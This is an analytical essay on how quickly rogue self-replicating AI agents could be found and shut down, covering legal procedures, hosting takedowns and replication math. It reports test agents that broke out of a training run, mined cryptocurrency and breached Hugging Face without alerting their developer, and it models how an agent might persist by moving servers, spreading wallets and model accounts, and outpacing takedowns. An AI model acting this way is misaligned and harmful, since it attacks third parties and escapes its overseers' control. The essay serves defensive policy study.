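A commercial host could watch its customers' outgoing traffic in a similar way. But ROME's behaviour was unusually easy to spot because nobody expects a training run to mine cryptocurrency or open a tunnel to the outside, whereas a customer might rent a server to do either.

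### Attempts to find agents sooner

Under OpenAI's new procedures, monitors read models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff then can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

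That would be a very large improvement on July, though it depends on people reading alerts more cautiously than they did on 27 June. The monitoring also covers only OpenAI's own systems.

Two hotlines that let AI agents report another agent's suspected misbehaviour opened in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes how they work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, built one for agents that can only fetch web pages. The agent writes its report into the address of the page it requests. The other takes reports from people and from agents with full internet access.

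The July agents would probably not have called a hotline. Of roughly 1,200, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Сизов describes some contrary evidence from a Google DeepMind study, in which some of 100 agents working on mathematics problems began to cheat and the agents reporting them eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. A hotline might therefore speed up detection where many agents work together and some object to what others do. An agent running alone on a rented server has no other agents around it to report it. Someone would also still have to check each report and find the machine.

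Better records would help with the later steps. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, under which participating companies would disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed logs. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, announces a bill in the US Congress meant to help organisations see agents inside their own networks.

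### How much time faster law could save

Faster legal action would not have shortened the July incident. OpenAI began stopping the test 11.7 days after the agents first contacted the internet, and only the last five and a half hours, about 2% of that time, came after the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI owned the machines, so it didn't need an order to shut them down. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it had cut the agents' access itself.

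If the host is another company and refuses to act without an order, the share of takedown time that instant law would remove is

L / (D + H + L)

where L is legal latency, D is the time to find the agent and its host, and H is the time the host takes to decide and comply. The table assumes that H is six hours. Its first column of results uses the nine days from July for D. The second supposes that investigators find a later server in one day, because they already know the agent's habits, keys or wallet. The legal latencies are only examples.

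| Legal latency | Share saved, first server (9 days to find) | Share saved, later server (1 day to find) |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the host acts voluntarily | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 10% | 44% |
| 14 days | 60% | 92% |
| 90 days | 91% | 99% |

The objection therefore holds for a first server if legal action takes a day or so, but not if it takes months. It also gets weaker each time the agent moves, because investigators don't have to repeat all the work of noticing and recognising it, while the prosecutor may still need a new order.

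The nine-day figure comes from a single case, and other cases could take more or less time. The July agents were noisy, their victim was technically very capable, and the company running them was already investigating. A quieter agent could go unnoticed for much longer, while one that attacks directly from its own server might be traceable the same day.

The table probably understates how much time faster legal procedures could save, because some of the time spent locating an agent is spent on those procedures. Hugging Face got the agents' logs directly from the Modal customer's machine. Investigators who can't do that have to ask the host for its records, and a host that wants a court order before it closes an account may also want one before it hands over a customer's details.

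But even if legal action took no time, the first server in the table would run for more than nine days and the later one for 30 hours. A self-hosted agent of the size Palisade tested could move in about an hour once it had a new machine, so it could leave the server long before anyone knew which host to contact.

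## How long legal action against a foreign host takes

Suppose investigators have traced the agent that attacked the hospitals to its second server, which belongs to a hosting company in the United States. The company will not close the account without a US court order. The prosecutor has no authority outside her country, so she has to ask the US government for mutual legal assistance. The United States is a useful example because its auditors have examined how it handles such requests.

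### The path of one request

She first needs approval at home. Mutual legal assistance covers criminal matters, so someone must have opened a criminal investigation and be able to name an offence. Breaking into hospital networks is clearly an offence, but if an agent has harmed nobody yet and only runs on a server it pays for, there may be no offence to name, in which case she can't use this route. Her superiors might approve the request in an afternoon if they are alarmed, or take weeks if they aren't.

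Then she drafts the request. It often has to wait for a translator, and it has to satisfy American law as well as her own country's. *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, surveyed the staff who handle requests from abroad. They reported that foreign authorities often assume a lawyer can order a company to produce documents, when US law requires a court order. To obtain the contents of an account, a request must show probable cause, meaning facts that make it probable that the account holds evidence of a crime. The papers go back across the border each time more information is needed, and one respondent wrote that "even some of our most sophisticated counterparts" often need at least one further round.

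Her draft then goes to her country's central authority, the office that handles treaty requests, generally part of the justice ministry. Officials there check it and send it to their American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.

The American office gives the request a case number and puts it in a queue. The office had earlier estimated that one attorney could manage 120 to 150 cases. In April 2021, 27 of the 28 attorneys on its two teams for incoming requests had more than 150 each, and two of them had at least 250. The office had hired 80 people between April 2018 and September 2020 but lost 79.

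The attorney who eventually opens the file checks it against the treaty and US law. Many treaties also require dual criminality, meaning the receiving state will search or seize property only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Hacking a hospital is a crime almost everywhere, so in this case the requirement should be quick to check. It could take much longer if the complaint were that an agent had bought a server under a false name.

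The office then applies to a court. Since 2009 it has been able to take any foreign request to the federal court in Washington. Before that, it had to find prosecutors in the district that held the evidence. If it needs a search warrant for data held by an internet company, an FBI agent swears to the facts. The judge's ruling may well be the fastest step, since the judge in an urgent American case described below ruled within a day.

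Finally, the FBI serves the warrant, the company complies, and FBI contractors remove any records that the warrant doesn't cover before the rest goes abroad. The FBI used to take 12 to 18 months on average to return its results. After it set up a dedicated unit in 2015, the average fell to about four months per item in a request, measured from December 2016 to May 2020.

A request to stop a machine would avoid some of this work, because nobody would have to filter records or send them to the prosecutor. But the treaties exist mainly to obtain evidence, and these durations come from requests for evidence. The prosecutor would probably have to ask the American authorities to seize the server, either as evidence or as an instrument of the crime. Seizing it would stop that instance of the agent, but if investigators only copied the disk, the agent would keep running even though she had her evidence.

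### Where the ten-month average comes from

Writers on mutual legal assistance often say that a request takes ten months on average. The figure comes from a December 2013 report by a group that President Obama had appointed to review US surveillance. The group, quoted in R Street Institute (2018), also said that some requests took far longer. It blamed a lack of resources and general inefficiency.

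The ten-month estimate was for one country, before it reformed its procedures, and it is hard to reconcile with the audit. If the FBI's part alone took 12 to 18 months on average, whole requests could have averaged ten months only if many never went to the FBI. That is quite possible, since some foreign authorities want only bank records. But the FBI now handles every request for data held by internet companies. If it also handled most of them in 2013, ten months was probably optimistic for the kind of request that matters here.

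Other estimates from those years vary widely. Criminal Law Practitioner (2016), a law journal, gives six weeks to ten months, or longer, for requests to the United States. Stanford CIS (2015), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, cites a 2013 UN study that found a median of 150 days. The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found response times of 6 to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. These estimates cover different countries and kinds of request, so there is little point in averaging them.

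The process has improved since then, at least in the United States. The Office of International Affairs cut its pending foreign requests from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, although the number then began to rise again. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) includes a survey of EU judicial authorities about their work in 2024. Asked for their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, 73% of respondents named the length of the procedure and 38% named the lack of a timely response in urgent cases. The ten-month figure is therefore too old to use as a current average, but several months is still a reasonable expectation for an ordinary request.

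Officials can prioritise an urgent request, but *Digital Security & Due Process*, a paper from Google, points out that other requests then wait longer. A ministry would probably accept that once for an agent attacking hospitals. If the agent moved every day, investigators would have to ask for priority every day, possibly from a different ministry each time.

### Other routes across a border

Mutual legal assistance is the slowest of the four routes below. Two of the others are open only to authorities in the European Union, and the fourth is a private lawsuit.

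| Route | Who can use it | Time | Data or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Prosecutors and courts, through central authorities | Estimates run from six weeks to two years | Mainly data; stops a machine only if the foreign state seizes it |
| European Investigation Order | Judicial authorities in most EU states | 30 days to accept the order, then 90 days to carry it out | Mainly data; stops a machine only if the other state seizes it |
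| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judicial authorities in EU states except Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Data only |
| Urgent injunction in the host's own courts | Anyone with a legal claim there | One day from filing to order in a US case from June 2026 | Can switch a machine off if it orders the host to do so |

A European Investigation Order lets a judge or prosecutor in one EU state have evidence gathered in another without a diplomatic request. The receiving authority has far less freedom to refuse than under mutual legal assistance, and for serious computer crime it generally can't refuse because the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. A 2014 directive sets standard time limits that add up to 120 days, but an authority that can't meet them may take longer if it explains why. A quarter of the respondents in Europol and Eurojust's survey listed missed deadlines among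 their main problems. For measures to stop someone destroying or moving evidence, the directive asks for a decision within 24 hours where practicable. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, so requests to them still go through mutual legal assistance. Ireland's absence matters because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, removes the second government from most of the process. An authority in one member state can now send an order directly to a service provider in another, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence package takes effect today* explains. Emerging Europe's *The EU's E-Evidence framework* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A production order requires the provider to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and a preservation order requires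 it to keep the data.

Neither order lets an authority shut anything down. A host that received a production order at noon could deliver its customer's payment records by eight in the evening and leave the server running. The records might still save a lot of time by revealing other servers the customer rents. It is too early to tell how often providers will meet the deadlines. In March 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the companion directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence framework goes live in August* (2026). EU law does set a one-hour deadline for some removal orders, but these cover only terrorist content.

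The fastest documented route is a lawsuit in the host's own country. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a page of court papers, records how quickly an American court acted in one case. Microsoft filed a complaint in Miami on 10 June 2026 against five unknown people behind two malware families. The judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day. On 23 June Microsoft asked for a change to the order, and the judge made it two days later. On 7 July the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided.

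Several features of that case would help against a rogue agent. The judge kept the file sealed at first, so the defendants had no warning. Microsoft didn't have to know who they were, and could notify them electronically, including through the web page. A hospital couldn't sue an AI agent, but it could sue the unknown customer who had rented the server, or ask for an order against the host.

But Microsoft had its evidence and arguments ready on the day it filed, so the single day doesn't include preparation time. It was also an experienced claimant in its own country's courts. A foreign hospital would need local lawyers and a claim that local law recognises. The orders went to domain registries and registrars, the companies that manage internet names, and did not require any host to shut down a server. A judge could probably order a shutdown just as quickly, but might first want to know what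 else was on the server.

### RedVDS: machines in five countries

RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month, faced legal action in several countries at once. It had some of the features that would make a rogue agent hard to shut down. According to ITPro's *Microsoft just took down notorious cyber crime marketplace RedVDS*, it owned no data centres and rented from five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. It advertised that a new machine would be ready within minutes, and customers paid in cryptocurrency. They could also wipe a machine and have it back with a new IP address in minutes, according to Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* (2026).

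RedVDS had been running since 2019, but Microsoft does not say when its analysts began tracking it. In its takedown announcement, Microsoft (2026) counts more than 191,000 organisations that attackers had broken into with RedVDS's help since September 2025, so the harm it could measure went back at least four months.

The operators exposed themselves by cloning one pirated copy of Windows onto every machine, so thousands of attacks carried the same computer ID. Microsoft's investigators subscribed to the service undercover and traced its cryptocurrency payments. The service's registered address was a demolished university building in the Bahamas.

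Microsoft then sued in Florida and in the UK, its first such case outside the United States. The pirated Windows gave Microsoft a legal claim. The company has not given the filing date in its accounts of the case, saying only that the matter "moved swiftly". By 14 January 2026, when it announced the operation, Microsoft had taken the two domains through which RedVDS sold and managed its machines, and German authorities had seized a key server.

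Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* reports that Microsoft went to court in Britain because a UK-based provider hosted some of the infrastructure. Accounts differ on which country's courts were responsible for the seizure of the domains. In *Fraud as a service*, a law firm's note, Walsh, Mercer and Bugg (2026) credit the British action. Microsoft credits the American courts and says the British suit helped it obtain information about the operators and their customers. Microsoft was a party to both cases, so its version is more likely to be right.

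Seizing the domains closed the online shop, but the machines that customers had already rented kept running, and some were still being used to attack people. To stop them, Microsoft used a partly automated system that notifies hosting companies of illegal activity and draws on local law to ask them to end it. Within a week of filing its civil case, Microsoft had taken down 95% of the machines.

That is a much better result than the ten-month average would suggest, and it came largely from notices to hosts. It also took far less time than RedVDS had already been in business. In this case, not every foreign server needed its own slow legal act.

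Some machines survived, though. Microsoft doesn't give the size of the fleet, but it counted more than 2,600 machines sending phishing messages in one month. If the fleet was about that large, some 130 machines were still running after a week. That would probably ruin a fraud business, which needs customers and a reputation, but a rogue agent could carry on from one machine. The agent would also have no shop to seize. If its software were free to copy, no software company could bring the claim Microsoft brought over a pirated licence, and another victim would have to sue. In January, Microsoft was still working to identify the people who ran the service.

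### Delays inside one country

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system quickly, even one running inside the country.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order could fail. For instance, officials might be unable to find the hardware, or might face uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act. The building might also keep running on backup power after losing its grid connection, as data centres did in two recent events. If the companies involved refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to get a shutdown, with the electrical grid as a weak fallback.

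Officials may also take too long to agree that a system is out of control, which can delay the request for an order. Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals don't solve these problems because they address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. Their white paper concentrates on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe.

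Cutting power to a data centre is much more drastic than closing one customer's account, so a judge would want stronger reasons for it. The finding therefore doesn't show that an American court would be slow to order an American host to suspend one server. The restraining order in Miami suggests that a judge might order this within a day or two of receiving a good application. But people would still have to find the machine, agree that it had to be stopped, write the application and make sure the host obeyed.

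All of that takes time even if the server is in the same city as the court. If the server is abroad, the case may also have to be translated, go through two central authorities, meet a second country's legal standards and wait its turn there. If a domestic case took two weeks from discovering the host to shutting it down, and the same case abroad took five months, the border would account for about 90% of the time. If the foreign court granted an urgent injunction, or the host acted on a notice, the border might account for almost none of it.

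### What the slow steps protect

Much of the procedure exists because a complaint can be wrong. An investigator's record of who was using an IP address may be out of date. Someone who wants a competitor offline may invent an attack, and an agent capable of breaking into hospitals could probably write a convincing false complaint. A judge with no stake in the investigation can ask for better evidence before a customer loses a server. In the United States, the constitutional basis for this review is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Criminal Law Practitioner describes how the Office of International Affairs checks foreign requests against the amendment and a federal privacy statute before they go to a court.

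Review by the host's own state also protects its sovereignty. Police who reach into a computer abroad are using their power where another government makes the law. *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) finds broad agreement among states that such intrusions can violate sovereignty, but also that there are often valid reasons for them. Similarly, if a government calls a critic's website a crime and asks for the server behind it, the dual criminality test lets a country that doesn't punish such criticism refuse. That protection would be lost if hosts had to obey every foreign order within the hour.

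Prosecutions can also fail when investigators ignore a limit on jurisdiction. Wilde and Landi describe a 2015 FBI operation against a website that sexually exploited children. Agents seized its server in North Carolina and used a warrant to send identifying software to the devices of more than 1,300 visitors. Some suspects later contested their charges successfully because the warrant was not valid outside the district where it was issued. The United States changed the rule in 2016, so one warrant can now cover devices in several districts if their locations are hidden, though a judge must still approve it.

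A single physical server often runs virtual machines for many customers, so officers who seize it may take a clinic's booking system offline along with the agent. Closing one account is usually much less harmful, but the account holder may be innocent, like the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over in July. A judge can require the host to keep a copy of everything it disconnects. In the Miami case, Microsoft asked that material connected with the domains be isolated and preserved until the dispute ended. The defendants had 21 days after being notified to answer.

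A court can move quickly without giving up review by making a temporary decision first and holding a fuller hearing afterwards. But an innocent customer may be offline for weeks before the court hears the other side, so judges are right to be stricter about shutting down a hospital's server than a suspected fraudster's domain.

A request gets no extra scrutiny during the months it waits for an attorney, so the wait protects none of these interests, and it can damage cooperation between states. In 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to criticise the United States for responding late, and the Office of International Affairs feared that other countries would become less willing to help with American cases. The Justice Department spent $3.57 million in 2015 and 2016 on a new system to track the requests but never finished it, and in 2021 the office was still using its old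 database.

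## When faster copying defeats takedown

The measured speeds lie so far apart that legal shutdown can look hopeless. Set out in full, the asymmetry argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can start work on a new server before the authorities can get an order against the old one and carry it out.
2. Each order reaches only one host.
3. Another host is always available.
4. The agent can pay that host.
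5. So the agent persists, however many orders the authorities win.

The argument also assumes that the agent tries to spread. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen no model do so unprompted, but a person could give it that goal. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats deliberate release as a separate threat from an agent acting on its own initiative, and warns that people with few resources may soon be able to carry out such a release.

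### A race between two rates

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues put the race into one line. An agent's lineage, meaning the original and all its copies, persists when

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The left side is the rate at which the agent brings new, working instances online, so a server it rents but can't get running doesn't count. The right side is the rate at which others shut instances down.

Chance complicates this a little, because even a fast-copying agent may lose its only server before it has made a copy. A birth–death process, the standard simple model of a population whose members appear and disappear at random, includes that risk. Suppose each instance makes c copies a day and runs for L days on average before someone shuts it down. Over its life it makes an average of

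m = c × L

copies. Let q be the chance that the whole line descended from one instance eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that instance is either a shutdown, with probability 1/(m + 1), or a copy, with probability m/(m + 1). After a copy there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = 1/(m + 1) + q² × m/(m + 1)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/m. If m is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out. If m is greater than 1, the chance that it dies out is 1/m, or (1/m)ⁿ if the line starts with n instances. Geritz, a mathematician at the University of Helsinki, derives the result for n instances in lecture notes.

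The table applies this to a single instance that makes one copy a day.

| Average takedown time | Copies made per instance | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 | 1% |
| 21 days | 21 | 5% |
| 9 days 6 hours | 9.25 | 11% |
| 30 hours | 1.25 | 80% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 100% |
| 8 hours | 0.33 | 100% |

If takedown takes eight hours, the agent's line of copies averages one and a half instances in total, including the original, and lasts about ten hours. If takedown takes 21 days, the line has a 95% chance of surviving. Starting with two instances instead of one then lowers its chance of dying out from 5% to about 0.2%.

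Cutting the takedown time from 90 days to 21 would be a great achievement for a justice ministry, but it would hardly change the outcome. Even at 9 days 6 hours, the earlier estimate for a first server with no legal delay, the line has an 89% chance of surviving. At 30 hours, the estimate for a later server, saving another six hours makes extinction certain. For extinction to be certain, takedown must take no longer than an average instance needs to make one successful copy, which would be one hour for an agent that copied itself hourly.

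### Where the simple model goes wrong

The 5% figure comes from a birth–death process, which assumes that a takedown is equally likely at any moment, so a few instances disappear within hours even though the average is 21 days. Nearly all of the 5% comes from cases in which the original goes offline before it copies itself. If every takedown took exactly 21 days, the chance of extinction would be less than one in a billion. The threshold would still be one copy per instance, so the eight-hour result depends much less on the timing assumption than the 5% does.

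The model also has no limit on growth. If each copy makes one more a day and the takedown time is 21 days, the average population after three weeks would be about 485 million. No agent could find or pay for that many servers, and it would attract a lot of attention long before then. The formula is only useful for the early days, when there are few copies.

Takedown rates may also depend on the number of instances. The model gives every instance the same chance of being shut down however many there are, which assumes that investigative capacity grows with the population. Suppose a team can close any account within eight hours but can't handle more than 30 a day. Once more than 30 instances are each making a copy a day, new copies appear faster than the team can remove them. But more copies also leave more evidence, which may make each one easier to find.

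Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study a different effect of numbers, in which agents that work together get better at breaking into machines. Their population grows when

κ × p(N) > μ

where p(N) is the chance that N agents succeed in a joint attempt to add more, κ is the number of agents added per existing member after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost during the attempt. If the agents don't cooperate, the chance of success is the same at any size and the population has no critical size. If they do, a small group can shrink while a larger group of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

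In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses, and doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2%. The group would then need about 463 agents to replace its losses. By the same formula, doubling the rate of losses would raise that threshold to about 1.7 million, which suggests that quicker takedowns could be very effective against agents of this kind. Such a large change also shows that the 463 figure is unreliable. The inputs are illustrative, and OpenAI's published data on groups of agents doing cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

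### An agent that moves without multiplying

An agent doesn't need a growing family to cause trouble. It could keep one instance running and replace it each time a host closes the account. If it runs for s minutes before each shutdown and loses d minutes in moving, the share of time it spends running is

s / (s + d)

If each new rental costs r dollars, the agent spends

1,440 × r / (s + d)

dollars a day on rentals, since a day has 1,440 minutes. The table uses $10 per rental. The six-minute move matches the criminal's control server, whose timing left out renting and payment, so it flatters the agent. An hour is closer to what a self-hosted agent would need.

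| Time before each shutdown | Share of time running, 6-minute move | Share of time running, 1-hour move | Daily cost of rentals, 6-minute move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 99.98% | 99.8% | $0.48 |
| 1 day | 99.6% | 96% | $9.96 |
| 8 hours | 98.8% | 89% | $29.63 |
| 1 hour | 91% | 50% | $218 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 14% | $900 |

Hourly shutdown still leaves the agent working 91% of the day, but it raises the agent's rental bill from 48 cents a day to about $218. The blogging agent that made about $200 in a week could have paid for a new $10 server roughly every eight hours, with nothing left for model fees. An agent with $10,000 and no income would run out of money in 46 days. Minimum rental periods can make hourly shutdown much more expensive. A self-hosted agent that takes an hour to move, and must pay for at least a $720 month of GPU rental each time, would spend at least $8,640 a day.

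Frequent shutdowns also give the agent more chances to fail. If 95% of its moves succeed and one failed move ends it, the agent lasts an average of 20 shutdowns, including the last. That takes about 14 months with a shutdown every 21 days, but only 20 hours with one every hour. This added risk of failure may be a bigger advantage of fast shutdowns than the costs they impose on the agent, since nobody has yet shown an agent that can find, rent and set up servers with close to 95% reliability.

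Both calculations assume that a spare copy or a small program elsewhere survives each shutdown to carry out the move.

### Finding every copy at once

Authorities could try to avoid the race by locating all the copies first and having the hosts close them at the same moment. If they have a probability p of finding each of n copies, and each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding them all is

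pⁿ

If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each of 20 copies, their chance of finding all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, they miss one copy. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

A takedown can still succeed if it misses some copies. If each instance, including each new copy, makes one copy a day on average, the population takes about three days to grow twentyfold. Sweeps that each remove 95% of the instances will shrink the population on average, and eventually eliminate it, if they happen more often than every three days. Sweeping that often is hard if each sweep needs a new round of foreign orders, and much easier if the hosts have already agreed to act.

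The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that investigators find each copy independently. If all 20 copies use the same wallet or contact the same address, one discovery may reveal all of them, and the chance of finding every copy could be close to 95%. If one copy is set up differently from the others, investigators may miss it in every sweep.

### What it took to contain Code-Red

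Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in computer worms. On 19 July 2001, the Code-Red v2 worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In their 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly and how widely defenders would have had to react to contain such a worm.

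"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" (2003) compared two ways of containing a worm, using simulations of Code Red. Address blacklisting blocks traffic from each infected machine once defenders have identified it. With content filtering, defenders work out a signature of the worm's code and block any message that contains it. The paper counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To meet that standard, even with every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, while filtering could start up to two hours after the outbreak began.

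The 20-minute limit is the same threshold as in the birth–death model. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. A machine therefore took 4.3 billion / (10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find a victim. Blacklisting succeeded if it cut off an average machine before that machine infected another.

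Closing a rogue agent's servers one by one resembles blacklisting, while cancelling a model account that all its copies use resembles filtering, because it also affects copies that nobody has found yet. Moore and colleagues note that filtering works no better than blacklisting if a worm changes its code for every victim. An agent whose copies have different accounts and wallets would pose the same problem.

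Coverage mattered as much as speed. When three quarters of customer networks filtered the worm after two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When the 40 largest internet providers did so instead, it reached fewer than 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a worm ten times as fast, even the 100 largest providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths, could not keep infections below 18%. Reacting in under a second didn't help, because the worm spread through the unfiltered paths.

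A rogue agent would copy itself much more slowly than a worm. A worm only has to send a short message to a machine that is already vulnerable, whereas an agent has to rent a server or break into one and then set itself up. If an agent made one copy a day, defenders would have a day to respond instead of 20 minutes. But hosts that never respond to complaints leave a gap, as unwatched paths do for a worm, and an agent that reaches such a host may stay there however quickly other hosts respond.

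### Accounts and wallets in common

Most takedown orders reach only one host. Reid and colleagues think that once a population of agents is loose, no party could enforce a shutdown across all the systems the agents use, because nobody has the authority to coordinate the operators of those systems. They add that an organisation might believe it had retired its agents while copies kept running, and that the copies' actions could still be traced to the organisation.

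An order can also target resources other than servers, and for an API-dependent agent the obvious one is the model account. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about such agents, describes this reliance on outside resources as the tradeoff for being so easy to copy.

In the birth–death model the instances fail one at a time, so a large population is almost impossible to wipe out. But if they all use one model account, closing it stops them all at once. If there is a 10% chance each month that the provider closes the account, the chance that it is still open after a year is 28%, however many instances there are. To survive the closure, the agent would have to open another account in advance or keep a second model available.

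Money can also be a weakness that copies share. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into one shared with the developer. Whoever controls a shared wallet can stop the copies from paying their bills or reproducing by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect the two shared-wallet arrangements to appear first because they earn the developer money. That would make the first such agents easier to stop, but the reasoning applies only to agents built for profit. Separate wallets protect copies best from interference, because a court would need to deal with each wallet or with the businesses that accept its payments.

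This premise is probably false for many of the agents people could build today. It comes closest to being true for a self-hosted agent whose copies keep separate funds, but such an agent has greater requirements of its own.

### Can anyone stop an agent from buying compute?

The premise that another host will be available is weakest for compute, the processing power that AI models run on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found, as RepliBench had, that models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. It also judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods, but that finding has quickly become dated. The report gave reason to expect this, because the length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

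Identity checks have to stop nearly all of an agent's attempts to get a new server. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) works out when a population of agents will die out if each agent needs approval to start others. If each agent makes b requests and each request has a probability p of approval, the average number of new agents per agent is b × p, and the population is certain to die out only if that average is 1 or less. In simulations with eight requests per agent, no population escaped when the average was 0.9, and 21% did when it was 1.1. The same calculation applies to hosts. If an agent can apply to eight hosts before losing its current server, they have to refuse at least 87.5% of applications, and if it can apply to 50, at least 98%.

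People who work on AI safety have disagreed over how hard such a blockade would be. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that the field was neglecting agents that copy themselves in the wild, and called for a nonproliferation treaty before the world reached a point of no return. In the online debate, one sceptic replied that it might be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The sceptic added that agents would become more visible the more work they did, and that if governments could agree to slow down AI development as a whole, they could presumably agree to deny rogue agents compute.

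Others thought this much too optimistic. Large numbers of GPUs are already in private hands worldwide, many of them gaming cards that nobody tracks, and an agent could get people to buy or rent them on its behalf. If some governments imposed strict controls, others might attract business by staying lenient. One participant mentioned having rented three machines the week before, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. The person who argued this side most fully conceded that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that the agents' position would get worse as sellers took more care over newer chips. They claimed only that eliminating every rogue agent might be very difficult.

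Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as stopping rogue agents. Qu and colleagues take a similar view, writing that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". The sceptic's case is stronger for large models. By an estimate from the same debate, a ten-terabyte model would need about 20 machines with eight H100s each. At the H100 prices Palisade gave, these would cost between $9,600 and $15,400 a day, and most hosts would notice such a customer. The sceptic's case is weaker for small models, which can run on one consumer graphics card. Keeping rogue agents few and small would still be well worth it, because it limits how many hospitals they can attack at once.

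### Copying uses up money

The premise that the agent can pay is much easier to accept for one server than for a growing population of copies. $10,000 would rent one A100 for at least seven months, but it would last only about six days if the agent and each of its copies made a new copy every day and ran for 21 days on average. Copying fast enough to outpace takedowns would therefore quickly exhaust the agent's money, unless new copies covered their own costs almost immediately.

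An agent with limited funds would have to copy itself slowly or only replace the instances it loses. Slow copying gives the authorities more time to take down each instance. If the agent keeps only two or three instances, the authorities could realistically act against all of them at once.

Qu and colleagues accept that fully self-supporting agents don't exist yet because earning a living is difficult. They reply that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time. It could earn enough from one narrow kind of work, or save in good periods for bad ones. This argument is reasonable, but it makes a stronger case for small-scale survival than for rapid growth.

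Running out of money may not stop an agent permanently either. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent running on blockchain infrastructure freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone who sends it money can revive it, even decades later. An ordinary hosting company usually deletes a server some time after the rent stops, so an agent on rented machines would need a copy stored elsewhere to be revived.

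### Defenders can automate too

Defenders can automate too, which weakens the argument that faster copying defeats takedown, because that argument compares software with people. Microsoft's partly automated notices removed 95% of RedVDS's machines within a week, and OpenAI wants shutdown procedures for severe cases that need no human involvement. If an agent makes a copy a day, defenders need to take each copy down in less than a day. Mutual legal assistance is far too slow for that, but a day is a long time for a computer.

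The Code-Red study gives some reason for hope. Moore and colleagues thought that defenders could fully automate containment, because recognising a worm well enough to block it is much easier than understanding the flaw it exploits and writing a repair. Most of the machines vulnerable to Code-Red took 16 days to get a fix. Similarly, a hosting provider could pause a suspicious server long before anyone had worked out what was running on it.

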